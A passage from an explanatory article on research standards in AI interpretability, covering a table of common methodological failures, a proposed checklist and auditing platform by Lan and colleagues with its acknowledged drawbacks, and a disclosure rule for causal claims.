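| No sanity check | The same method on a random model or scrambled labels |
| A feature that misses cases of its concept | Measuring how many cases it catches, then testing whether absorption explains the misses |

The list has no entry for blinding, anchoring or pre-registration. Like the survey's grades, it focuses on the evidence rather than the person or model judging it.

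Lan and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. They think a new field benefits from working freely at first, and that researchers don't yet agree on good practice. A checklist can also create a false sense of rigour, since a study may pass every item and still be wrong. They therefore want guidelines to set minimum requirements, and advise against relying on an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice. The platform would also need enough active users, which it may not get.

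*Position* mentions a more basic objection, that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, and answers that its disclosure rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. Under a similar rule for labels, a researcher could use an untested label to find a feature, but could not cite it as evidence of what the feature represents.

Lan and colleagues published their paper in July 2026. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent challenge and called for established reporting practices.
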